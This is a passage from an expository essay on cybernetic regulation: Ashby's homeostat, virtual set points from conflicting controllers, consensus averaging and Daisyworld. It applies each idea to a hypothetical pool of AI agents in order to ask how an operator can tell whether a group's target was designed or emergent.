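All of this assumes that the load comes to rest, as Ashby thought systems generally do. Ashby (1962) based a general theory on this assumption in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, in a passage that Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* reproduces. Most of the states a system can be in are not equilibria, so a system moving toward equilibrium leaves many states and stays in a few. Ashby regarded this as selection in a perfectly objective sense and concluded that every machine selects as it goes to equilibrium.

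The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notes on *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, admires the theory but calls parts of it overstated. His counterexample is a chaotic Hamiltonian system, an idealised mechanical system that loses no energy to friction and can pass through nearly all the states open to it without coming to rest in any of them. Shalizi proposes replacing "equilibrium" with "attractor" in the theory and finding out where Ashby's results then fail. An attractor is a set of states that a system moves towards and then stays in. It may be a single resting state or a cycle that the system repeats for ever.

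The criticism does not affect the homeostat, because its magnets lose energy to the water in their troughs, but it matters more for the pool. Agents that react to an hour-old reading may all postpone work when the machines are already emptying and all resume it when they are already filling, so the load swings between 45% and 75% every day. Because the load stays within the operator's limits, nothing makes the agents change their behavior. The load averages 60%, although no one is trying to keep it there.

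Ashby himself conceded in 1952 that one could devise patterns of behaviour that never cross the limits and yet are not stable, but he called them bizarre and expected practical factors to eliminate them. They may be common among agents that respond late to shared information. A monthly average would hide such a cycle, but the operator can detect it by plotting the load hour by hour.

### Who supplies the limits

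Whether or not the system comes to rest, someone or something has to set the limits on which states are acceptable. In a section on what he called the control of aim, Ashby showed how easily an outsider can change the system's goal. If the outsider moves the limits, the system searches for a way to stay inside the new ones. Changing what the system senses can also change its goal, even if the limits stay the same.

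Ashby describes an ultrastable system that keeps its own variables between 0 and 10 and receives a signal from some outside quantity A. A signal of 5A − 20 stays in that range only while A is between 4 and 6, so the system will end up holding A near 5. If someone changes the signal to 5A + 5, the same system will hold A within one unit of zero. Ashby also imagined a machine that seeks bright light. It would head for red places if its sensor had a red filter, and for green places if the filter were green. A monitoring tool that reads too low would likewise shift the range the agents hold, and whoever maintains the tool would have changed the target, perhaps without knowing it.

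A person can also impose a target without changing the limits or the sensors. Ashby did this in a training experiment in which he connected three units and acted as the trainer. He pushed the first magnet, and if the second moved in the same direction, he punished the machine by forcing the third past its limit, which made the switches step. This happened on the first two tests. On the next three, the second magnet moved the opposite way.

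Someone who opened the machine afterwards would have found values from a table of random numbers, with no instruction to move one magnet against the other. Yet the machine behaved as Ashby had demanded, because he had kept disturbing it until it did. An operator could impose a load limit on a pool of agents in the same way, by restarting them whenever the load passes 70%. The limit would not appear in any instruction or configuration file, and the record of restarts might be the only evidence of it.

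According to Ashby, an ultrastable system whose limits are in the wrong place may pursue an inappropriate goal or fail to react when it should. He pointed out that any ultrastable system must start changing its behaviour some way before its essential variables reach real danger, or the change will come too late. He compared a system with misplaced limits to a girl of seven who could not feel pain. She crawled over rocks until the skin came off her hands and knees, and her mother several times found her leaning against a hot stove.

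The system accepts anything that keeps it inside its limits, so the result can be "adapted" without being desirable. Ashby equated being adapted with being stable in this way. Shalizi, reviewing *The Self-Made Tapestry* in The Bactra Review, called his definition "more than a little Pickwickian", meaning that it gives the word a private sense. In the definition that appears in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat*, the cybernetician Klaus Krippendorff wrote that one may interpret the essential values as the machine's goal, and that its changes of structure are adaptive relative to them.

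Ashby's 1952 paper "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?" argues that it can. The designer does not need to know the good moves, because a machine can produce variations at random and keep those that succeed, as natural selection does. The homeostat's search works on the same principle. But the goal of a chess machine that outplays its designer is still to win at chess, and the search did not produce the standard by which the machine keeps or rejects variations.

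Ashby gave a more general reason in 1962. He held that an organisation is good only relative to some criterion and context. For example, the connections that the homeostat found with the glass fibre on were good while it was there and bad as soon as he took it off. Likewise, a pool that rests at 74% is good by the operator's limits but bad for a team that needs a third of the machines free.

In the same paper, Ashby argues that a machine cannot improve its own organisation. By "organisation" he meant the rule that takes a system from its present state to its next one. If that rule seems to vary with the state, the system has a more complicated rule that does not vary. If something outside the system changes the rule, the system has not changed itself. Berrisford (2017), in *More on self-organisation varieties*, quotes Ashby's verdict on systems that supposedly turn themselves from bad to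 good: "No machine can be self-organizing in this sense." According to Ashby, a machine can appear to do so only when a second machine coupled to it makes the changes. In the homeostat, the magnets seem to improve themselves, and the relays and switches are the second machine. Jeffrey Goldstein, introducing a reprint of the 1962 paper, adds that the homeostat's novelty came entirely from random resetting and not from any inborn tendency to change.

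The homeostat reorganised itself only if one counts the switches as part of it. If it is the magnets alone, something outside it did the reorganising. Gershenson and Heylighen (2003), in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, follow Ashby in treating organisation as partly a relation between a thing and its observer, and conclude that any dynamical system can count as self-organising under a suitable description. Calling the twenty agents self-organising therefore does not show who chose their target. It is more useful to ask what makes them abandon one arrangement for another, and who set that condition. In the example, the condition is the range of 40% to 80%, which the operator wrote.

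The homeostat's relays are inside the machine and respond whenever a magnet passes about 45 degrees, whatever pushed it there, but Ashby chose that angle. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) nevertheless treats essential variables as intrinsic to a system, because crossing their limits sets off a reorganisation from within. On this basis, it brings Ashby close to theories that living things have purposes of their own. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo has also used Ashby's work in an account of purpose in living things.

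Ashby thought that an animal's genes specify its essential variables and their limits, and that natural selection shaped the genes. He thought this could have happened in small steps. A single mutation that made an animal change its behaviour when in distress might already improve its chances of survival, and later mutations could add to it. Neither a designer nor the individual animal would then have chosen the limits.

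## How a group can hold a value that no member was given

On Ashby's account, an investigator could in principle find the homeostat's limits in its relays and an animal's limits in its genes. A group may defend a value that no member represents as a target, called a virtual set point, so searching the members would not reveal it. A virtual set point can arise when members pull the same quantity toward different values, or when the side effects of their separate activities offset each other. Members can also average their values with one another's until they share a value that none of them started with.

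### Members that pull toward different values

Imagine a cart on a rail, tied to the zero mark by a spring that stretches 1 cm for each unit of force. Two motors act on the cart, one with a set point of 20 cm and the other with a set point of 26 cm. Like the thermostat, each motor pushes in proportion to its own error:

uᵢ = gᵢ(rᵢ − x),

where x is the position of the cart, rᵢ the motor's set point and gᵢ its gain. If an outside force d also acts on the cart, it comes to rest where

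x = Σuᵢ + d.

Putting the first line into the second and collecting the terms in x gives

x = (Σgᵢrᵢ + d)/(1 + Σgᵢ).

The thermostat's equation was x = (g·r + d)/(1 + g). The two equations are the same if g is the sum of the motors' gains and r is

R = Σgᵢrᵢ/Σgᵢ,

which is the average of their set points, each weighted by its gain. Any number of such controllers therefore behave like one controller that is as strong as all of them together and whose set point lies somewhere among theirs.

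Suppose the motor set to 20 has a gain of 300 and the motor set to 26 has a gain of 100. Then R = (300 × 20 + 100 × 26)/400 = 21.5. With no outside force, the cart rests at 21.45 cm. A force of 40 units would move the cart 40 cm if the motors were off, but moves it only 40/401, or about 0.1 cm, with both running. A single motor with a gain of 400 and a set point of 21.5 cm would hold the cart in the same places.

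Measuring each motor's force would reveal the conflict. When the cart is at 21.45 cm, one motor pushes it forward with 455 units of force and the other pulls it back with 434. Only the difference of 21 units stretches the spring, and neither motor reaches its set point.

The sociologist Kent McClelland demonstrated the effect in 1993, at a meeting of researchers in perceptual control theory, using two controllers that acted on the same variable. Martin Taylor writes in *Powers of Perceptual Control* that an experimenter who pushed on that variable would have found what looked like one controller, with a gain equal to the sum of the two gains and a set point between the two set points. Taylor calls this a "Giant Virtual Controller".

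Because of the weighting, someone can change the group's value without changing any member's set point. If an engineer raises the second motor's gain from 100 to 300, the virtual set point rises from 21.5 to 23, although the motors are still set to 20 and 26.

The computer pool could work the same way. Suppose that seventeen of the twenty agents aim for the operator's 60%, three follow a designer's default of 80%, and all of them react equally strongly. The group's virtual set point is (17 × 60 + 3 × 80)/20 = 63%. If the group has the gain of 9 from the earlier disturbance test, and the agents' jobs would demand 85% of capacity if no agent adjusted anything, the load settles at (9 × 63 + 85)/10 = 65.2%. Neither 63% nor 65.2% would appear in any agent's instructions.

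### Why a disturbance test cannot tell the difference

Taylor illustrates the problem with an imaginary game. Players stand around a large, slippery table and slide pebbles at an ice-hockey puck. Each hit nudges the puck roughly in the direction of the throw. Each player has privately chosen a spot for the puck and throws less often as it gets closer to that spot. The puck jitters around the average of the chosen spots. If half the players choose spots near one end of the table and half near the other, it hovers in the middle, though perhaps nobody wants it there.

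An observer called Dee, whom the players cannot see, now moves the puck around, and each time it returns to the same place. She takes the pebbles away to test whether the table is shaped like a bowl, and the puck stays wherever she puts it. She gives the pebbles back and covers the table with fog, and again the puck does not return. She defensibly concludes that some entity, which she names Con, has a target for the puck and uses the players to see and move it, although no such entity exists.

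Dee's checks rule out a passive equilibrium, such as a marble resting in a bowl, but they cannot show whether the players share a target. As Taylor says, an experimenter who can only disturb the variable gets exactly the same results from a virtual controller as from a real one.

Dee could learn more by sending some of the players away. If Con existed, the rest would still bring the puck to the old place, but more slowly. If Con did not exist, the puck would move to the average of the remaining players' chosen spots. The operator of the pool could likewise pause the three agents that aim for 80%, and the virtual set point would fall from 63% to 60%.

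Sometimes many members together form a real controller. Taylor (2005), in *Control by individuals and societies*, gives the example of a company in which some people report sales figures, others compare the figures with a target, and others change prices or advertising in response. No single person is the controller. Taylor argues that most social systems are not control systems in this sense, because they are full of feedback loops but have no goal state and no clear line between inside and outside. If one agent in the pool measured the load, another compared it with 63% and a third cancelled jobs, the group's set point would be in the second agent's instructions, so it would not be virtual.

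A group can appear to control a quantity that none of its members monitors. In an example adapted from Taylor, p is the load on the pool's processors and m is the load on its memory. One agent limits p + m, and another, whose designer gave processors more weight, limits 1.2p + 0.8m. An investigator who disturbed p and m might conclude that the pair was controlling 1.1p + 0.9m.

Members that tolerate small errors complicate the test further. Suppose one agent aims for 60% and another for 70%, and each ignores deviations of up to 6 points. Neither acts while the load is between 64% and 66%, so together they defend a range 2 points wide, although each alone would tolerate a range of 12. If they ignored only 3 points, their tolerated ranges would not overlap, and at least one of them would be pushing at every load. In a larger group, a small disturbance may prompt only one or two members to act,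 and a large one nearly all of them. Taylor concludes that such a group reacts weakly to small disturbances and much more strongly to large ones, so an investigator who tried only small disturbances would underestimate its gain.

### When conflict escalates

Integral action, which removes the remaining error of a single controller, has a different effect on controllers in conflict. Suppose each motor on the rail keeps changing its force for as long as its error lasts:

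duᵢ/dt = kᵢ(rᵢ − x),

where kᵢ determines how fast the force changes. Both motors could stop only if the cart were at 20 cm and 26 cm at once. With k at 300 for the first motor and 100 for the second, the cart settles at exactly 21.5 cm, where 300 × 1.5 equals 100 × 4.5. Every second, one motor adds 450 units of force in one direction and the other adds 450 in the opposite direction. The cart stands still while both forces keep growing.

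The escalation ends when one motor reaches its maximum force. That motor can no longer push back harder, so the other moves the cart to its own set point and holds it there. If the motor set to 26 cm reaches its limit first, the cart goes from 21.5 cm to 20 cm. If the motor set to 20 cm reaches its limit first, the cart goes to 26 cm, even though the motor set to 20 cm was reacting three times as strongly. McClelland's controllers accumulated error in the same way, and the virtual controller appeared only while their conflict was escalating.

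In the pool, some agents might submit more jobs with each day that the load stayed below their target, while others cancelled more with each day that it stayed above theirs. A chart of the load would be flat even as the numbers of jobs submitted and cancelled both climbed. When one side hit a quota or used up its budget, the load would jump to the other side's target, although nobody had changed an instruction.

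### Agreement by averaging

This kind of conflict disappears if the members bring their set points together. In one simple method that engineers have studied, each agent repeatedly moves its value toward the values of its neighbours, the agents it can observe. *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules* (Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse, 2003) analyses a model of this type by Vicsek and colleagues. Points move across a plane at the same speed, and each one keeps adjusting its heading to the average of its own and its neighbours' headings. In simulations, all the points could end up moving in the same direction without anyone coordinating them.

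Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, write the basic rule as

dvᵢ/dt = Σ(vⱼ − vᵢ),

where vᵢ is agent i's value and the sum runs over its neighbours j. If every link works in both directions and the links connect the whole group, all the values converge on the average of the starting values. The reason is that each link raises one agent's value by as much as it lowers the other's, so the total never changes. The size of the group doesn't matter. Olfati-Saber and colleagues give the example of a million agents that each communicate with only six others and still arrive at the average for the whole million.

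Suppose agents A, B and C start with different values for the right load for the pool. B exchanges values with both A and C, but A and C are not in contact. In each round, every agent moves its value a quarter of the way toward each neighbour's value.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 60% | 85% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 63.8% | 78.8% |
| 2 | 55.3% | 64.7% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 57.7% | 64.9% | 72.4% |
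| Eventually | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The result depends on who observes whom as well as on the starting values. *Synchronization in complex networks* (2008), a review, reports that when some links work in only one direction, the group reaches the plain average only if every agent observes as many others as observe it. If A could also see C's value, but C could not see A's, the three would agree on about 71%. C would then account for half of the result, B for a third and A for a sixth. Someone who gave A access to C's messages would raise the group's value by six points, probably without intending to.

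Agents that only average their values do not defend the result. If someone changes one agent's value from 65% to 95% after the three have agreed, they settle at 75% and do not return to 65%. To defend 65% against changes in load, each agent also has to use the agreed value as its set point for the load. The agreed value then differs from a virtual set point, because every member represents it as a target.

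If the two motors first averaged their set points, they would agree on 23 cm, not the 21.5 cm that their conflict produced, because averaging ignores their gains. They would then hold the cart at 22.9 cm by pushing in the same direction with forces of about 17 and 6 units, whereas before they pushed against each other with more than 400. Taylor calls it collaborative control when people adjust their own set points to match a group's, as a newcomer might do to belong, and coordinated control when they accept a set point from a leader.

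Under the averaging rule, a leader is an agent whose value never changes. All the others converge on that value, whatever they started with. If C kept its value at 85%, A and B would both end at 85%, and if someone changed A's value, it would return to 85%. A group with one leader therefore does defend its members' agreement against changes to the followers' values.

Two leaders with different values make agreement impossible. With A fixed at 50% and C at 85%, B would settle at 67.5%, matching neither. Olfati-Saber and colleagues also point out that if the group's task is to compute the average, a single agent whose value never changes will make the result wrong, although all the others still agree.

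A leader in this sense does not need any authority. Suppose one agent broadcasts its monitoring tool's reading as its recommended load, and the tool freezes at 65%. If the other agents keep averaging, they will all move to 65%, just as they would if the operator had appointed that agent and given it the figure.

### Regulation as a side effect

In all these cases the agents were trying to bring about some value of the quantity, or at least to agree on one. Taylor reserves the term "collective control" for several controllers acting on a variable that each is controlling. He distinguishes this from the combined side effects of people who are each controlling something else. His example of such side effects is climate change. Everything people do takes energy, much of it from fossil fuels, so together they warm the Earth, though presumably nobody is aiming for a warmer planet.

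Taylor concedes that the two can be hard to tell apart, but the distinction matters because when a variable is only a side effect, its movement creates no error for anyone, so there is no general reason to expect resistance. Taylor expects the warming to continue unless people begin to control it collectively.

Side effects can nevertheless regulate something. James Lovelock proposed in his Gaia hypothesis that life helps keep the Earth habitable, and critics objected that this would require foresight or planning by living things. He answered them with Daisyworld, an imaginary planet whose sun slowly grows brighter and where only black and white daisies live. Watson and Lovelock (1983) worked out the equations in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*.

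Black daisies absorb more sunlight than bare ground does, so they are warmer than their surroundings and they warm the planet. White daisies are cooler and cool it. Both kinds grow best at 22.5°C and cannot grow at all below 5°C or above 40°C:

growth = 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − T)²,

where T is the temperature of the daisy's own patch. While the sun is dim, black daisies do better, because they are warmer, and their spread raises the planet's temperature. As the sun brightens, the white daisies gain ground and reflect more of its light.

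Watson and Lovelock worked out the steady state without a computer. When both populations are steady, births balance deaths in each. The two kinds have the same death rate and compete for the same bare ground, so they must also grow at the same rate. The growth curve is symmetrical around 22.5°C and the black daisies are always warmer, so they must be as far above that temperature as the white ones are below it. With Watson and Lovelock's figures, black daisies live at 27.5°C and white daisies at 17.5°C, however bright the sun is. The daisies restore these temperatures after a disturbance even though, as Watson and Lovelock put it, "no physically real reference temperature exists within the system".

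In *Daisyworld*, a review of 25 years of work on the model, Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008) report that the two kinds of daisy coexist while the sun's brightness is between 0.75 and 1.38 times its standard value. As the sun brightens across that range, a lifeless planet would warm from about 6°C to about 52°C under the model's equations. With daisies, the average temperature falls from about 26°C to about 20°C. In a disturbance test, the daisies would more than cancel the sun's effect.

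Watson and Lovelock also tried to break the regulation. They assumed that white clouds formed above the black daisies, so that both kinds cooled the planet. The white daisies died out, but the black ones went on regulating the temperature. This happens because daisy growth peaks at a certain temperature, so whichever way the daisies push the temperature, they eventually reach a point where pushing it further slows their growth.

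The regulated temperature comes from the daisies' growth curve, which peaks at 22.5°C. If it peaked at 30°C instead, the black daisies would settle at 35°C and the white ones at 25°C, and the planet's temperature would rise too. No daisy compares the temperature with 22.5°C, just as nothing in Wirtshafter and Davis's model of body weight compares the animal's weight with a target. But Watson and Lovelock largely determined the temperature the planet would hold when they chose the temperature at which its daisies grow best. In *Exo-Daisy World*, Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank (2024) gave the planet a star whose brightness fluctuates at random, and found that the temperature still stayed close to the optimum they had chosen. It strayed further at the cold and hot extremes when the daisies tolerated a wide range of temperatures.

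According to Wood and colleagues, evolutionary biologists complained that the modellers had picked species with exactly the right properties to regulate temperature. A black daisy warms both its own patch and the planet, so the trait that helps it in the cold also happens to reduce the cold. Most real organisms are not like this. The criticism leaves open whether species that nobody had picked would regulate anything.

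### Members chosen at random

Dyke and Weaver (2013), in *The Emergence of Environmental Homeostasis in Complex Ecosystems*, answered that question with a model that sets both properties at random. Each species is most abundant at a random value of an environmental variable, between 0 and 100. Each also pushes the variable up or down with a random strength, and pushes harder the more abundant it is. A species that thrives in the cold may therefore make its surroundings either colder or warmer. The species don't compete, and they interact only through the variable.

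In one run with 100 species, Dyke and Weaver applied a steadily growing outside force. Without life, this force would have driven the variable up faster and faster. Instead, the variable stayed nearly constant for a while, jumped to a higher value, and stayed nearly constant there. During each of these periods, the species' combined push grew to match and oppose the outside force. Nobody had specified the values where the variable settled.

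Two species are enough for this if the one that prefers lower values pushes the variable up and the one that prefers higher values pushes it down. If the variable then falls, the first species becomes more abundant and pushes it back up, and if it rises, the second pushes it back down. Dyke and Weaver call this rein control, because a rein can only pull, so a rider needs one on each side to steer. Each random species is equally likely to push up or down, so a pair has a one in four chance of having the right combination. In the other cases, both species push the same way or they drive the variable out of the range between their preferred values.

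Each species in a regulating pair pushes the variable away from the value it prefers. The species that prefers low values raises the variable, and would make its own conditions worse if the other species were absent. Dyke and Weaver conclude that regulation need not benefit the species that produce it.

With many species, regulation appears wherever their combined effect changes from raising the variable to lowering it as the variable increases. As Dyke and Weaver add species, the number of such points rises and then levels off. This number depends on how wide the whole range is compared with the range that each species tolerates. The exact shape of the species' response makes little difference.

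If a strong enough force moves the variable to a new value, the variable may stay there after the extra force is removed, and it then takes a large change in the opposite direction to bring it back. A pool regulated in this way might run at 65% until an unusually busy month moved it to 75%, and then stay at 75% when demand returned to normal.

Dyke and Weaver also ran the model with several environmental variables. As they added variables, the number of stable combinations grew exponentially, but the chance that a random starting point would reach one without leaving the permitted range fell roughly linearly. They assumed that species respond much faster than their environment changes, which favours regulation. Wood and colleagues report that delays between temperature and growth can make Daisyworld oscillate.

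In a group whose members keep changing, regulation may arise more often than the one-in-four chance for a random pair suggests. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, considers a single system, such as a planet, that varies at random and has no population or offspring. The system soon leaves states that don't last and stays longer in those that do, so an observer will tend to find it in a long-lasting state. This resembles Ashby's account of selection, but Arthur also requires each state to be about as lasting as the ones just before it, so that improvements can build up.

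Arthur shows how much keeping partial successes matters with a combination lock that has 23 wheels of letters. At one guess per second, spinning all the wheels every time would take about 10²⁵ years to find the combination. If each wheel stops when it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes. The homeostat does something like spinning all the wheels every time. A group of agents that changed a few habits at a time could find a stable arrangement much faster, but this process selects for stability, whether or not the result is what the operator asked for.

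Some biologists would not call any of this regulation. *Regulation in ecological systems* (Leite, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter concept, from Bich and colleagues, under which regulation requires a specialised subsystem that can change how the rest of the system works. The homeostat's switches come close to meeting this requirement, but Daisyworld has nothing similar. The stricter concept helps to separate kinds of mechanism, but it doesn't settle whether the load will return after a disturbance, because a group without such a subsystem can resist just as strongly.

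So far the evidence comes mainly from models. *A synthetic microbial Daisyworld* proposes building a real Daisyworld in a test tube, with engineered microbes that stabilise the acidity of their surroundings. Microbes are suitable because they grow best at a particular acidity. However, the paper also cites a case in which microbes keep changing the acidity until it kills them all.

Suppose some agents in the computer pool start indexing old files whenever the machines respond quickly, and others delete stalled jobs, which pile up when the machines are busy. No agent monitors the load, but indexing increases when the load falls and deletions increase when it rises, so the load returns to a level somewhere in between. If the agents instead resubmitted stalled jobs, a high load would create more work until the pool stopped functioning.

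If the operator showed the agents in the first group a false figure for the load, nothing would change, because they never look at that figure. The operator could easily conclude, wrongly, that they were not regulating the load. Writing a lower target into their instructions might not work either, if they carried on indexing and deleting as before. To lower the load, the operator would have to change the habits that produce it, for example by having the agents delete stalled jobs sooner.

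## What makes a target designed, and how to test for it

Suppose the operator of the computer pool wants a load of 60%, so they make the agents delete stalled jobs sooner and keep adjusting the delay until the load settles there. No agent monitors the load, so an investigator who searched the agents for a target would find none and might wrongly conclude that 60% had emerged from their interaction.

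People can impose a value on a group in at least three ways. They can specify it, by putting it in an instruction, an objective, a reward or a limit. They can select it, by choosing or training an arrangement of agents because it yields that value. Or they can maintain it, meaning that they can reset it and do correct departures from it. A household thermostat's 20°C setting is usually designed in all three senses. Someone set the dial to 20, the manufacturer chose parts that would hold the room at whatever temperature the dial shows, and the householder turns the dial back if a guest moves it.

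People may have specified less of a group's target than it seems. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired language-model agents at random and had each choose a name from a list. Both agents gained points if their names matched and lost points if they didn't. Groups of 24 settled on a single name, although no instruction favoured one and no reward depended on the whole group agreeing. The researchers had given each pair a reason to match, but had not specified which name the group would adopt. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), which answers critics of the experiment, points out that some other studies explicitly reward agreement across the whole group. Strictly speaking, such studies cannot test whether group-wide agreement results from purely local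 incentives.

An operator who foresees a load of 65% has selected it only if they would have chosen different agents had the forecast been 75%. For example, an operator who would have bought the same agents under either forecast because they were cheap did not select the load.

### Where a target is stored and where it came from

Suppose fifteen of the pool's twenty agents are instructed to hold the load at 60%, and the other five were trained to prefer 80%. All twenty correct errors with the same high gain. The group then defends the average of their set points, weighted by gain, which is (15 × 60 + 5 × 80)/20 = 65%.

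A virtual set point, which no agent has as its own target, can still be designed. If the operator wants 60% and cannot retrain the five agents with a target of 80%, the operator can tell the other fifteen to hold 53.3%. The average target is then (15 × 53.3 + 5 × 80)/20 = 60%. The operator chose that 60% as deliberately as if every agent had it as a target.

Engineers already build systems that pursue a goal none of their parts has. In actor-critic learning, a common way of training a system through rewards, one component, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, chooses an action based on those predictions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) models the critic as aiming only for accurate predictions and the actor as aiming only for a high prediction. Neither aims for a high reward, but together they pursue one, which is why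 engineers combine them.

An agent can also store a target that no person gave it. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which six AI agents kept their identities, routines and memories in text files. The software fed these files back to the agents, which could also edit them while they worked. If an investigator found the line "keep the load at 65%" in such a file, the line alone would not show whether a person wrote it or an agent added it after noticing what the load usually was, but the file's editing history could.

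### Hard cases

Two operators share the pool. One tells ten agents to hold the load at 50%, and the other tells the remaining ten to hold it at 70%. If all the agents react equally strongly, the group defends 60%. The operators specified both targets, but neither specified 60% for the group or arranged the agents to produce it. By the definition used so far, 60% is an emergent set point, even though anyone with both sets of instructions could calculate it.

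Neither operator simply maintains the 60% load, either. The first could bring it down to 50% by changing the lower instruction to 30%, and the second could bring it back to 60% by changing the higher one to 90%. They could keep escalating like the two motors with integral action. To an investigator who saw only the load, both operators would seem to be leaving it alone, even though neither wanted that value.

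Sometimes an operator sets only limits. If agents told to keep the load between 40% and 80% settle near 74%, the range is designed but the position inside it is not, because the operator would have accepted 58% just as readily. An investigator therefore needs to decide whether to ask if the operator chose the range or the specific value, since the answers differ.

Training can also leave a preference that nobody intended. When Ashery and colleagues let agents choose from the whole alphabet, the groups systematically converged on the letter A, because individual agents overwhelmingly preferred it from the start. Probably nobody trained a language model so that groups of its copies would name things A. The five agents' preference for a load of 80% might similarly be a side effect of training that rewarded them for finishing jobs quickly.

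This preference is not a designed value in any of the three senses, and it is not an emergent set point either, because each agent had it before interacting with the others. An investigator who rules out one category therefore cannot assume the other. An unintended preference like this is part of the model, so every copy has it and it will appear in any pool that uses the model.

In the last case, the reason for the target changes over time. Suppose a faulty monitoring tool leads the agents to agree on 65%, and the operator finds that the pool runs well and decides to keep it there. From then on, the agents hold 65% because the operator maintains it, even though the value began as an accident. If the operator also writes it into the agents' instructions, it becomes a specified value too.

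An operator who is content with a 65% load may look the same as one who has adopted it as a target, because neither has to do anything while the load is steady. If the load drifts to 70%, the operator with the target brings it back to 65%, while the other may be just as content with 70%.

### Using interventions to find an objective

The disturbance test shows that something defends a value. Kenton and colleagues change the circumstances in which an agent acts to find out what it is trying to achieve. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

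Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. By heading right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and by heading left, with probability 0.30. If the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has time to learn this, it starts heading left. It also starts heading left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

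The mouse adapts to both changes, but it cares about its position only as a way to get cheese. An experimenter can show this by breaking the link between the mouse's position and its chance of getting cheese. The mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, because its position no longer affects that chance. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm uses such interventions to classify the direction as the mouse's decision, its position as a means, and getting the cheese as its objective. They prove that the method gives the right answer under five assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available response. They worked out their examples on paper.

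It matters whether a test changes a value once or changes the rule that produces it. A batch of extra jobs on one afternoon changes the load once, while a permanent change to how load affects job speed gives the agents something to adapt to. For example, the operator could reserve a few machines for each agent's own jobs, so that load on the shared machines no longer slowed those jobs down. If the agents then stopped limiting their use of the shared machines, they had been holding the load down only to keep their jobs fast. If they kept holding the load at 65%, the load itself would be among their objectives.

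None of this shows who gave an agent its objective, but the method can include the process that created the agent. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat will still switch the device on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its creation process together do count as an agent. An investigator can use similar reasoning to find out whether the designer selected a value of 65%, by asking what the designer would have built if the same parts had produced 75%.

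The method has trouble telling operators and agents apart in the cases where it would be most useful. If a human and a robot share one objective, the algorithm attributes all their decisions to a single agent. It would do the same with an operator and agents who all wanted a load of 60%. The result also depends on what the investigator includes in the model. If a real decision is missing, the algorithm may label its effects as decisions, so an investigator who left out the operator could mistake the agents' instructions for a decision.

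*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) extends this approach to groups. It compares a model that includes every member with a simpler one in which a single agent replaces the group. The simpler model is valid if it predicts the group's behaviour both with and without interventions on the members. In the actor-critic example, a model with one reward-maximising agent passes this test, which justifies treating the actor and critic together as pursuing something that neither component pursues.

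They also tried the idea on five simulated countries with 1,000 citizens in all, where each country voted on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and trained a neural network to predict how each change would alter the preferences of the country as a whole. Then they tested the network on 500 new changes, comparing its predictions with a forecast that pollution would stay at its original level.

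| How each country decides | Error when countries are treated as agents | Error of the constant forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that encourage honest voting | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The first row is mainly a check on the method, because the mathematics guarantees that a country using such payments behaves like a single agent. The second row is more informative because its result wasn't guaranteed. Whether, and to what degree, citizens act like one agent depends on how their country combines their preferences. But the result would be the same whether or not someone had designed the voting rule to produce a certain level of pollution.

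Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, members whose decision rules never change can form a collective agent only in a trivial sense. The two motors on the rail have fixed set points and gains, so under those conditions they can defend 21.5 cm without being a nontrivial collective agent. Finding a virtual set point is therefore not enough to show that a group is one.

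To find out where a target came from, an investigator can change the specification, replace members, rerun the group from other random starts, reset the value, or ask the agents. Kenton and colleagues have published a method of changing rules and observing what adapts. Researchers who study conventions among language models already rerun groups and try to overturn their conventions, and there is also published work on questioning agents. Replacing members to expose a virtual set point follows from Taylor's analysis of virtual controllers. The procedures for the computer pool, including the sensitivity measure, are constructed examples and have not been tried on real agents.

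### Changing the specification

If the operator changes the fifteen agents' instruction from 60% to 50%, a load that the operator had fully specified should fall by ten points. A load that owed nothing to the instruction should stay at 65%. With five agents still aiming for 80%, the group moves to

(15 × 50 + 5 × 80)/20 = 57.5%.

The load falls by 7.5 points for a change of 10, a sensitivity of 0.75, which is the fifteen agents' share of the group's total gain. If each of the other five reacted three times as strongly, the fifteen would have half the total gain and the sensitivity would be 0.5.

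The group's value is also sensitive to the trained preference. If the designer retrained the five agents to prefer 70%, the load would fall from 65% to 62.5%, a quarter of the change in preference. The operator's instruction thus has three-quarters of the influence on the group's value and the training has one quarter, so the origin of a target in a group like this is a matter of degree.

Dividing the 65% itself in the same way would be a mistake, because the shares depend on whether the operator measures used or idle capacity. For used capacity, the instructions seem to contribute 0.75 × 60 = 45 points and the training 0.25 × 80 = 20, so the instructions' share is about 69%. For idle capacity, the same group would hold 35%, with 30 points from the instructions and 5 from the training, so the instructions' share would be about 86%. The sensitivity is 0.75 on either scale.

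The table compares four groups that all hold the load at 65% while the operator's instruction is 60%.

| How the group comes to hold 65% | Load after the instruction changes to 50% | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All agents follow the instruction, but their monitoring tool reads five points low | 55% | 1 |
| All agents follow the instruction, with a gain of 9, and would demand 110% of capacity if unrestrained | 56% | 0.9 |
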